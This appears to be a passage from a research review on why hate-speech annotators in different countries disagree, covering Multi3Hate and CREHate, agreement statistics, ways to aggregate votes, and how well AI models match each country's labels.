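Nationality can matter even when annotators agree with people from another country more often than with people from their own. If 60% of Singaporeans and 90% of Americans object to a post, the countries differ by 30 points. Yet two Singaporeans will agree 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²), while a Singaporean and an American will agree 58% of the time (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1). The second figure is higher because Americans are nearly unanimous and most Singaporeans share their view.

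The result does show that Singaporeans are divided, which fits the low agreement (alpha) that Lee and colleagues report among them. They suggest comparing Singapore's Chinese, Malay and Indian residents, whose differing views a single country label may hide. Their own survey groups all Singaporean annotators under "Asian".

Davani and colleagues used the method from GRASP to compare agreement within each region in the 21-country data with agreement between that region's members and everyone else. A ratio of 1 between the two means that people in a region agree with outsiders as much as with each other.

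| Region | Agreement within | Agreement with outsiders | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sub-Saharan Africa | 0.14 | 0.10 | 1.36 |
| North America | 0.14 | 0.11 | 1.31 |
| Western Europe | 0.14 | 0.11 | 1.22 |
| Arab countries | 0.13 | 0.11 | 1.17 |
| Latin America | 0.13 | 0.11 | 1.15 |
| Oceania | 0.12 | 0.10 | 1.15 |
| Indian region | 0.10 | 0.10 | 1.04 |
| Sinosphere | 0.09 | 0.09 | 1.00 |

Only the top three ratios remained significant after a correction for running many tests. The chance-corrected agreement scores are all very low, partly because the team chose many comments that people had already disagreed about. Two raters from the same region are therefore only slightly more likely to agree.

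The Sinosphere's ratio combines China, whose ratings are unusually low, with three other countries. People in each country might agree with their compatriots much more than the regional figure suggests, so the ratio does not show that the region lacks shared norms.

When the team grouped people by their moral values instead of by region, the ratios for the six groups ranged from 0.75 to 1.46. The group at 1.46 was more distinct than any region, but members of the group at 0.75 agreed with outsiders more than with each other.

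Cai and Zafarani also built a model that predicts how an individual CREHate annotator will label a post. It correctly predicted 77.4% of labels with a component representing the annotator's background, such as nationality, religion and gender, and 76.2% without it. The gain of about one percentage point suggests that background adds little to what the model can predict from the text alone. But they doubt whether the model captures culture. It predicted that female annotators would rate insults as more hateful than male annotators would, whether the insults targeted men or women.

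### Who was in each national sample

Bui and colleagues did not balance their national panels by age, education, politics or religion, so a difference between two panels may reflect who happened to be on them rather than their countries.

| Share of annotators | USA | Germany | Mexico | India | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 30 | 30% | 69% | 76% | 70% | 61% |
| Bachelor's degree or higher | 54% | 61% | 71% | 94% | 93% |
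| Liberal or moderately liberal | 56% | 70% | 61% | 44% | 31% |
| Not religious | 46% | 72% | 51% | 2% | 77% |

The American and Indian panels differ on every row of the table. If young graduates everywhere object to more memes than older people with less education, some of what looks like an Indian view comes from the Indian panel's age and education.

But age alone is unlikely to explain much of the pattern. The German and Indian panels were almost equally young, yet they agreed on only about 69% of memes, the second-lowest rate of any pair. The American and German panels differed greatly in age but agreed most often. Controlling for age did not remove the regional differences in the 21-country study either.

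Lee and colleagues tested whether CREHate labels differed between demographic groups and found significant differences by country, education, race and gender, but not by the other characteristics they tested. Race overlaps heavily with country in that dataset, since 77% of the South African annotators were Black and 87% of the American ones were white. A difference between the South African and American annotators' labels could therefore come from either country or race.

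Researchers should correct for the Indian panel's high education, which mostly results from who uses Prolific. Religion is different, because most people in India are religious, and this may be one reason Indians and Americans judge jokes about gods differently. Comparing only Indians and Americans of the same religion would remove part of the national difference that the study set out to measure.

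Matching the panels on one characteristic at a time may not be enough either. Prabhakaran and colleagues cite a study of chatbot safety ratings in which neither race nor gender made a substantial difference by itself, but combinations of the two did. Matching on every combination is impossible because CREHate has 1,064 annotators, and Cai and Zafarani calculate that seven of the characteristics it records allow about 91 million combinations.

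### What informants and statistics each miss

The informants could notice things that vote counts don't show, such as a second meaning in a Hindi caption or a stereotype that Indians don't know. Both methods miss national differences that don't change the majority. If all five Indians and three of the five Americans call a meme hateful, the countries count as agreeing, and nobody asks an informant why the Americans were split.

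Informants can't know how the vote would have gone with five other annotators. They also know less about the reasons for a stranger's vote than the annotator who cast it, and Cai and Zafarani point out that even annotators may be unable to tell whether their nationality, their religion or both led them to a label.

The statistics are therefore better for estimating how much of the disagreement would recur with new panels, while the informants' explanations are more useful for understanding why it would. The 84.6% is best read as the share of disagreements for which someone familiar with both countries could offer a cultural reason.

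### A study that would settle the question

More votes per meme would remove most of the uncertainty. DICES-350, one of the datasets used in GRASP, shows that this is feasible, since each of its 350 chatbot conversations has safety ratings from the same 104 people. A similar study of the United States and India could work as follows:

1. Recruit 50 people in each country through the same website, with similar ages and levels of education.
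2. Have everyone label all 300 memes over several sittings, for a total of 30,000 labels. The original American and Indian panels supplied about 3,000.
3. Split each country's annotators at random into two panels of 25, many times over, and compare disagreement within countries with disagreement between them.
4. Fit a model with terms for annotator, country, meme and country by meme.
5. Before anyone sees the labels, ask bicultural informants to predict which country will object more to each meme, and why.

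With alphas like those in Multi3Hate, two panels of 25 from the same country should disagree on about 8% of memes, compared with 17% for panels of five. If the American and Indian panels also disagreed on about 8%, most of the original 33% would have come from small panels and unmatched samples. If they still disagreed on 25% or 30%, the country would account for most of the disagreement, and the model would separate the effect of general strictness from differences over particular memes.

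The predictions would test whether informants understand the difference between the countries. Informants can easily find a reason after seeing the votes, but those who don't understand the difference should predict its direction correctly only about half the time. If informants did much better than that on the memes where the large panels differed, their reasons would deserve more trust. Researchers could also compare success rates across themes.

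Even this design would not separate the effect of translation from that of nationality. Adding the test with bilingual Indians would, though Indians fluent in English may judge memes differently from other Indians.

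## What to do with conflicting labels

When labels from different countries conflict, the right response for dataset builders and moderators depends on the cause. Adding more votes won't fix a bad translation, for example, and if annotators disagree about jokes about religion, a better translation won't change their views.

| Cause | Response | Original votes |
|---|---|---|
| Language error | Correct the translation and collect new votes | Discard, because people judged a different text |
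| Unclear definition | Add a rule for the disputed case and collect new votes | Keep separate from the new ones |
| Missing knowledge of an event or stereotype | Give annotators neutral background and ask again | Keep both sets |
| Different norms or views of minorities | Record the disagreement | Keep |
| Chance or carelessness | Collect more votes | Combine with the new ones |

When annotators lack the background to understand a meme, votes cast with and without that background are both useful. Those cast without it indicate how ordinary viewers in a country will take the meme, and the rest indicate whether those viewers would object if they understood it.

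### Five labels for the Cologne meme

For the meme captioned "just in time for new year in cologne", the country label was "hate speech" in Germany and "non-hate speech" in the United States, Mexico, India and China. A dataset builder could handle this conflict in five steps:

1. **Compare the translations.** An error is unlikely in such a short, literal caption, but this check comes first because a correction would make the old votes useless.
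2. **Look at the vote counts.** If only three of the five Germans objected, recruit more annotators before looking for a cause.
3. **Close gaps in the definition.** The United Nations definition doesn't name refugees, although its open-ended list could cover them. The builder should decide and tell every panel.
4. **Add background.** Give annotators a neutral account of the night and the argument over refugees, then let them vote again.
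5. **Keep the disagreement that remains.**

Suppose the Mexican and Indian majorities switch to "hate speech" after step 4, while a comparison group that read an irrelevant text does not. Missing knowledge would then explain two of the four conflicts with Germany. If the Americans and Chinese now understand the joke and still don't call it hateful, more briefing would only push them towards the German answer. The builder should record both the original split of one to four and the split of three to two after the briefing.

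### How far a tighter definition helps

Detailed rules can make labeling more consistent. Cisco researchers Berlin and Swanda (2026) tested this in *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* by replacing one-paragraph definitions of harmful content with rulebooks, including one for harassment that runs to more than 300 lines. When AI models from different companies disagreed about a conversation, another AI traced the disagreement to a gap in the rules and drafted a correction for a person to approve.

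Pairs of models using the short definitions gave different labels to between 2 and 66 of every 1,000 real ChatGPT conversations, depending on the model and the type of harm. The strongest models gave different labels to fewer than 3 of every 1,000 when they used the rulebooks.

Hate speech labels had less room for improvement. In a separate set of 392 conversations, labels based on short and long definitions differed on at most 2%. Berlin and Swanda think this is because a sentence about protected characteristics is enough to define the category. But the set came from a safety benchmark with no hate speech category, so most of the conversations were probably easy to label as harmless, whereas captioned memes on divisive topics require much more interpretation.

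A rulebook also can't settle a conflict of values, because annotators can apply a rule consistently without agreeing with it.

### Four ways to combine the votes

After correcting the avoidable errors, the builder can combine the remaining votes in several ways. Suppose all five German annotators called the Cologne meme hateful, as did two of the five in each of the other countries. These counts are invented, but they produce the real country labels.

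Suppose also that the 25 annotators fall into three clusters based on how they labelled other memes. This meme was called hateful by 10 of the 11 annotators in the first cluster, 2 of the 7 in the second and 1 of the 7 in the third.

| Method | Result for the meme |
|---|---|
| One pooled majority | Hate speech, by 13 votes to 12 |
| A label per country | Hate speech in Germany, non-hate speech in the other four |
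| Full distribution of votes | 52% hate speech overall: 100% in Germany and 40% in each other country |
| Clusters of annotators who agree | Hate speech in one cluster, non-hate speech in two |

The pooled majority is the simplest method, but its result depends heavily on who is in the pool. If one German changed their vote, the label would be "non-hate speech". If the builder had recruited ten Germans instead of five, and all ten had voted "hate speech", that label would have won by 18 votes to 12.

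Many datasets make it impossible to check for this kind of imbalance. Tonneau, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *From Languages to Geographies*, surveyed 75 hate speech datasets in eight languages and found that the English ones generally don't record where the posts or the annotators come from. When the team traced the users behind roughly 50,000 English tweets in these datasets, most were in the United States or Britain.

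A single label for all countries will also be wrong for some of them. The best choice is the label most countries favour, but it contradicts one of the five country labels when the split is four to one, and two when it is three to two. In Multi3Hate, 30% of items split four to one and 26% split three to two, so the majority label contradicts 16.4% of all country labels (0.30 × 1/5 + 0.26 × 2/5). In CREHate, it contradicts 12.4%.

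A single label per country avoids this loss but hides how divided each country is. The full distribution of votes keeps that information if the builder stores it by country. Otherwise, "52% hate speech" could mean that Germany disagrees with everyone else or that every country is evenly split. Five votes per country are also too few to estimate accurately what share of its people consider a post hate speech. If two of five annotators do, the 95% confidence interval for the whole population runs from about 5% to 85%.

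Clustering annotators by their labels can reveal groups that cross national borders, such as people in several countries who object to any joke about religion. This requires annotators who have labelled many of the same items. Multi3Hate's annotators worked in fixed batches, so many pairs never judged the same meme.

The safest choice for a dataset builder is to publish every vote with an anonymous annotator number and the annotator's country, because nobody can recover the individual votes from the majority label. Other researchers can then calculate any of the four results.

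### A test of clustering

Belay, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Majority Voting*, tested annotator clusters on hate speech datasets in English and 12 African languages. They measured how often each pair of annotators agreed, grouped those who agreed most, and took a majority label within each group. They then trained models in several ways and compared them with one trained on the ordinary majority label.

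| What the model learned from | Average macro-F1 (out of 100) |
|---|---|
| The overall majority label | 61.2 |
| Clusters, with a separate model for each | 69.0 |
| Clusters, treated as several labels for one post | 73.6 |
| Clusters, with one shared model and an output for each | 73.9 |

The shared model's average gain of nearly 13 points depends heavily on isiZulu, where the score rose from 21.0 to 89.7. Without isiZulu, the average gain is 8 points.

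Clustering may have contributed little to the improvement. In seven of the 13 datasets, the number of annotators equalled the number of labels per post, so the team treated each person as a cluster. In the other six, the shared model averaged about 72 with clusters and 71 with a separate output for each annotator, compared with 64 for the majority label, so most of this model's improvement came from keeping people's votes separate during training. Clusters still need less computation than individual outputs when a dataset has hundreds of annotators.

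The experiment doesn't show that minority views are preserved, either. Belay and colleagues combined the clusters' answers by vote and compared the result with the original majority label, so a model could score well while ignoring a small cluster whose members are always outvoted.

### Whose judgement should count

Xu and Jurgens argue that combining annotators' votes is a moral choice as well as a technical one, because a consensus label can erase minority views. For hate speech, the main options are to follow the judgement of the local majority, that of the targeted group, or a single international standard.

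One option is to use the label chosen by most local annotators, who know the country's language and history and have to live with what its platforms allow. Local judgement is especially useful for words whose meaning differs between countries. Tonneau and colleagues point out, for example, that "Paki" is a neutral abbreviation in Pakistan but a racial slur in Britain.

The strongest objection is that a national majority can outvote the minority under attack. Suppose a group makes up 10% of the population, and all its members find a post hateful but nobody else does. A random panel of five will include the at least three group members needed for a majority less than 1% of the time. Recruiting more annotators makes such a majority even less likely, because a larger panel's makeup tends to be closer to the population's.

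One CREHate post from Singapore calls the attitude of Malays, a minority there, "holier than thou" and sickening. Lee and colleagues report that most annotators in Australia and Britain labelled it hate speech, but most in Singapore did not. Singaporeans may have understood the complaint better than outsiders did, or the majority may have been used to hearing Malays described this way. The country label doesn't show which explanation is right or how any Malay annotators voted.

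Majority voting does not protect a minority when the majority is indifferent, although majorities sometimes defend minorities, as the German panel apparently did over the Cologne meme.

Members of the targeted group bear most of the harm and often recognise coded insults that others miss. Giving their votes priority would also solve the problem of the 10%.

A group rarely has one view, as the disagreements over reclaimed slurs showed. Someone therefore has to decide who speaks for the group, and that choice can silence a minority within it. Members may also want to suppress fair criticism of their own leaders or beliefs.

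Xu and Jurgens describe Jury Learning, a method that predicts how individual annotators would vote and lets a developer choose the make-up of the jury. A developer could give refugees half the seats for the Cologne meme, for instance. This makes the choice of judges explicit, but Xu and Jurgens warn that the predictions may reflect stereotypes about a group if there is little data from it. Collecting more data means asking people to disclose their religion, sexuality or migration history, which puts their privacy at risk.

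A single international standard treats users equally and can protect minorities who are despised in their own country. It also suits platforms where a post made in one country reaches people in many others.

The Multi3Hate panels disagreed even though they all used the United Nations definition of hate speech. People have to interpret any shared standard, and the interpreters' norms can become the rule for everyone. If developers train moderation models mainly on American and British posts, an "international" standard may be Anglo-American in practice.

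The three approaches can be combined. International rules are easiest to justify for extreme content, such as calls to kill members of a group, because people in different countries largely agree about it. For milder material, a platform could follow the local majority but require a human review whenever many members of the targeted group object. It could also hide a post in one country and leave it up elsewhere. Reviewers would still have to decide the hard cases, but a majority vote would no longer override a minority's objection without review.

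### How models matched the country labels in 2024

Moderation models also match some countries' judgements more closely than others', even if nobody intended this. Bui and colleagues used five vision-language models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, to label the Multi3Hate memes. They tested each model in five languages, with and without the caption typed out in the prompt, for 50 settings in all. The models' labels were closest to the American labels in 42 settings, and furthest from the Indian labels in 30 and the Chinese labels in 19.

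GPT-4o, the best of the five models, matched 75.8% of American labels and 63.1% of Indian ones when given the English memes. Newer models have replaced all five, so these scores are mainly of historical interest.

Part of the gap could come from how readily a model labels memes as hate speech. Americans labelled the fewest memes hateful, so a model that rarely used the label would match them best even without drawing on any information about American culture. This can't explain the whole gap, because GPT-4o matched China's labels (68.7%) better than India's, although the Chinese annotators labelled more memes hateful than the Indian annotators did.

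Unstable labels might also lower a model's score for a country, since no model can predict a majority that depends on who was on the panel. Lee and colleagues checked this in CREHate. The older GPT-4 matched 80.6% of American labels and 74.7% of Singaporean ones. On posts where all five annotators in a country agreed, it matched 95.3% of the American labels and 87.1% of the Singaporean ones. The gap between the countries grew from about 6 points to 8, so divided panels were not its main cause.

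GPT-4o's accuracy on the English memes in Multi3Hate averaged 69.8% over the five countries. A model that gave the same answer for every country could reach 83.6%, because the best single label for each meme differs from only 16.4% of the country labels. GPT-4o could therefore have gained nearly 14 points without adapting to any country.

### Changing the prompt or training the model

Bui and colleagues tried to make models follow a country's labels by adding its name to the prompt, but this generally lowered the models' agreement with those labels. Adding "Germany", for example, lowered GPT-4o's score on the German memes by 2.0 points. On CREHate, naming the country made little difference to GPT-4's results.

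Writing the prompt in a country's main language did not significantly improve the match with that country's labels. With Hindi prompts, another model, Qwen2-VL 72B, improved its match with Indian labels by 5.1 points. But its match also improved by 6.1 points with German labels and 6.5 with Chinese labels, so the improvement was not specific to India.

Training on labels worked better. The team trained a smaller version of the model, Qwen2-VL 7B, separately on each country's labels. They trained it on two-thirds of the memes at a time and tested it on the rest.

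| Labels used for testing | Before training | Trained on the same country | Trained on the best other country |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 67.4% | 71.5% | 70.1% |
| Germany | 67.2% | 74.1% | 73.2% |
| Mexico | 68.2% | 72.3% | 71.9% |
| India | 62.3% | 69.4% | 68.8% |
| China | 65.3% | 71.9% | 71.8% |

Training on Indian labels raised the model's match with Indian labels by 7.1 points, the largest gain for any country. Training on Chinese labels raised it by 6.5 points, so using Indian labels added only 0.6 points, or about two memes out of 300. The model seems to have learned mostly how to do the task and very little about India. A country's own labels worked best in all five cases, which suggests a real but small national effect.

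### Why a later study seems to disagree

Wang and colleagues (WWW 2026) conclude that worked examples and prompts in the meme's own language improve detection. This appears to contradict the earlier result. For the examples, native speakers chose one meme per label as typical of the culture.

The table gives average macro-F1 across memes in six languages.

| Model | English prompt, no examples | Native prompt, no examples | Native prompt with examples |
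|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.663 | 0.671 | 0.683 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.621 | 0.553 | 0.656 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.574 | 0.549 | 0.613 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 0.522 | 0.492 | 0.557 |
| CogVLM2 19B | 0.482 | 0.287 | 0.528 |
| InstructBLIP 7B | 0.314 | 0.386 | 0.593 |

Native-language prompts alone lowered the score for four of the six models, so the two studies mostly agree on this point. Adding examples to those prompts improved all six models' scores and raised them above the scores for an English prompt without examples. Bui and colleagues did not test examples.

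Examples can show a model where a dataset's creators draw the line between hateful and harmless speech, but a country's name or the prompt's language does not. Cai and Zafarani found something similar when they asked Llama 2, an older language model, to predict individual annotators' votes in CREHate. Adding an annotator's background to the prompt changed accuracy from 57.2% to 56.8%, while adding some of the person's earlier labels raised it to 61.5%.

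The studies also measured different things. In Multi3Hate, annotators from five countries labelled the same memes, so researchers can see whether a model's judgements move from American towards Indian ones. Wang and colleagues used a different set of memes for each language and compared the models' answers with the labels in each set. A higher score on the Arabic memes means that a model matched the Arabic labels better, but nobody knows how annotators elsewhere would have labelled those memes.

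### More recent results on CREHate

In a 2025 test, Cai and Zafarani had GPT-5 predict individual annotators' votes in CREHate without training on the dataset. It was right 71.1% of the time, compared with about 76% for much smaller, older models that had been trained on it. These figures aren't comparable with GPT-4's 80.6%, because one person's vote is harder to predict than a majority vote.

In *CALM*, Shen, Cai and colleagues (2026) returned to the country labels with a system built on the open model Qwen3-32B. The system separates a post's basic meaning from its cultural terms and from cues such as tone and formality. It then checks whether its answer fits the cultural profile it has inferred, and revises the answer if it doesn't.

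| | United States | Singapore | Average of five countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 80.6% | 74.7% | 78.2% |
| CALM | 85.3% | 81.4% | 83.7% |

The gap between the United States and Singapore shrank from 6.0 points to 3.9. But Shen and colleagues trained their system for the task, while GPT-4 was not trained for it. Ordinary training on CREHate labels, without the cultural components, might have produced much of the improvement.

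CALM's average is also below the 87.6% that a system could reach by giving each post the same answer for all five countries, so it doesn't prove that the system can tell the countries apart. A better test would use only the 692 posts on which the countries disagree. One answer per post could match at most about 72% of those labels, so a system would have to vary its answers by country to score higher.
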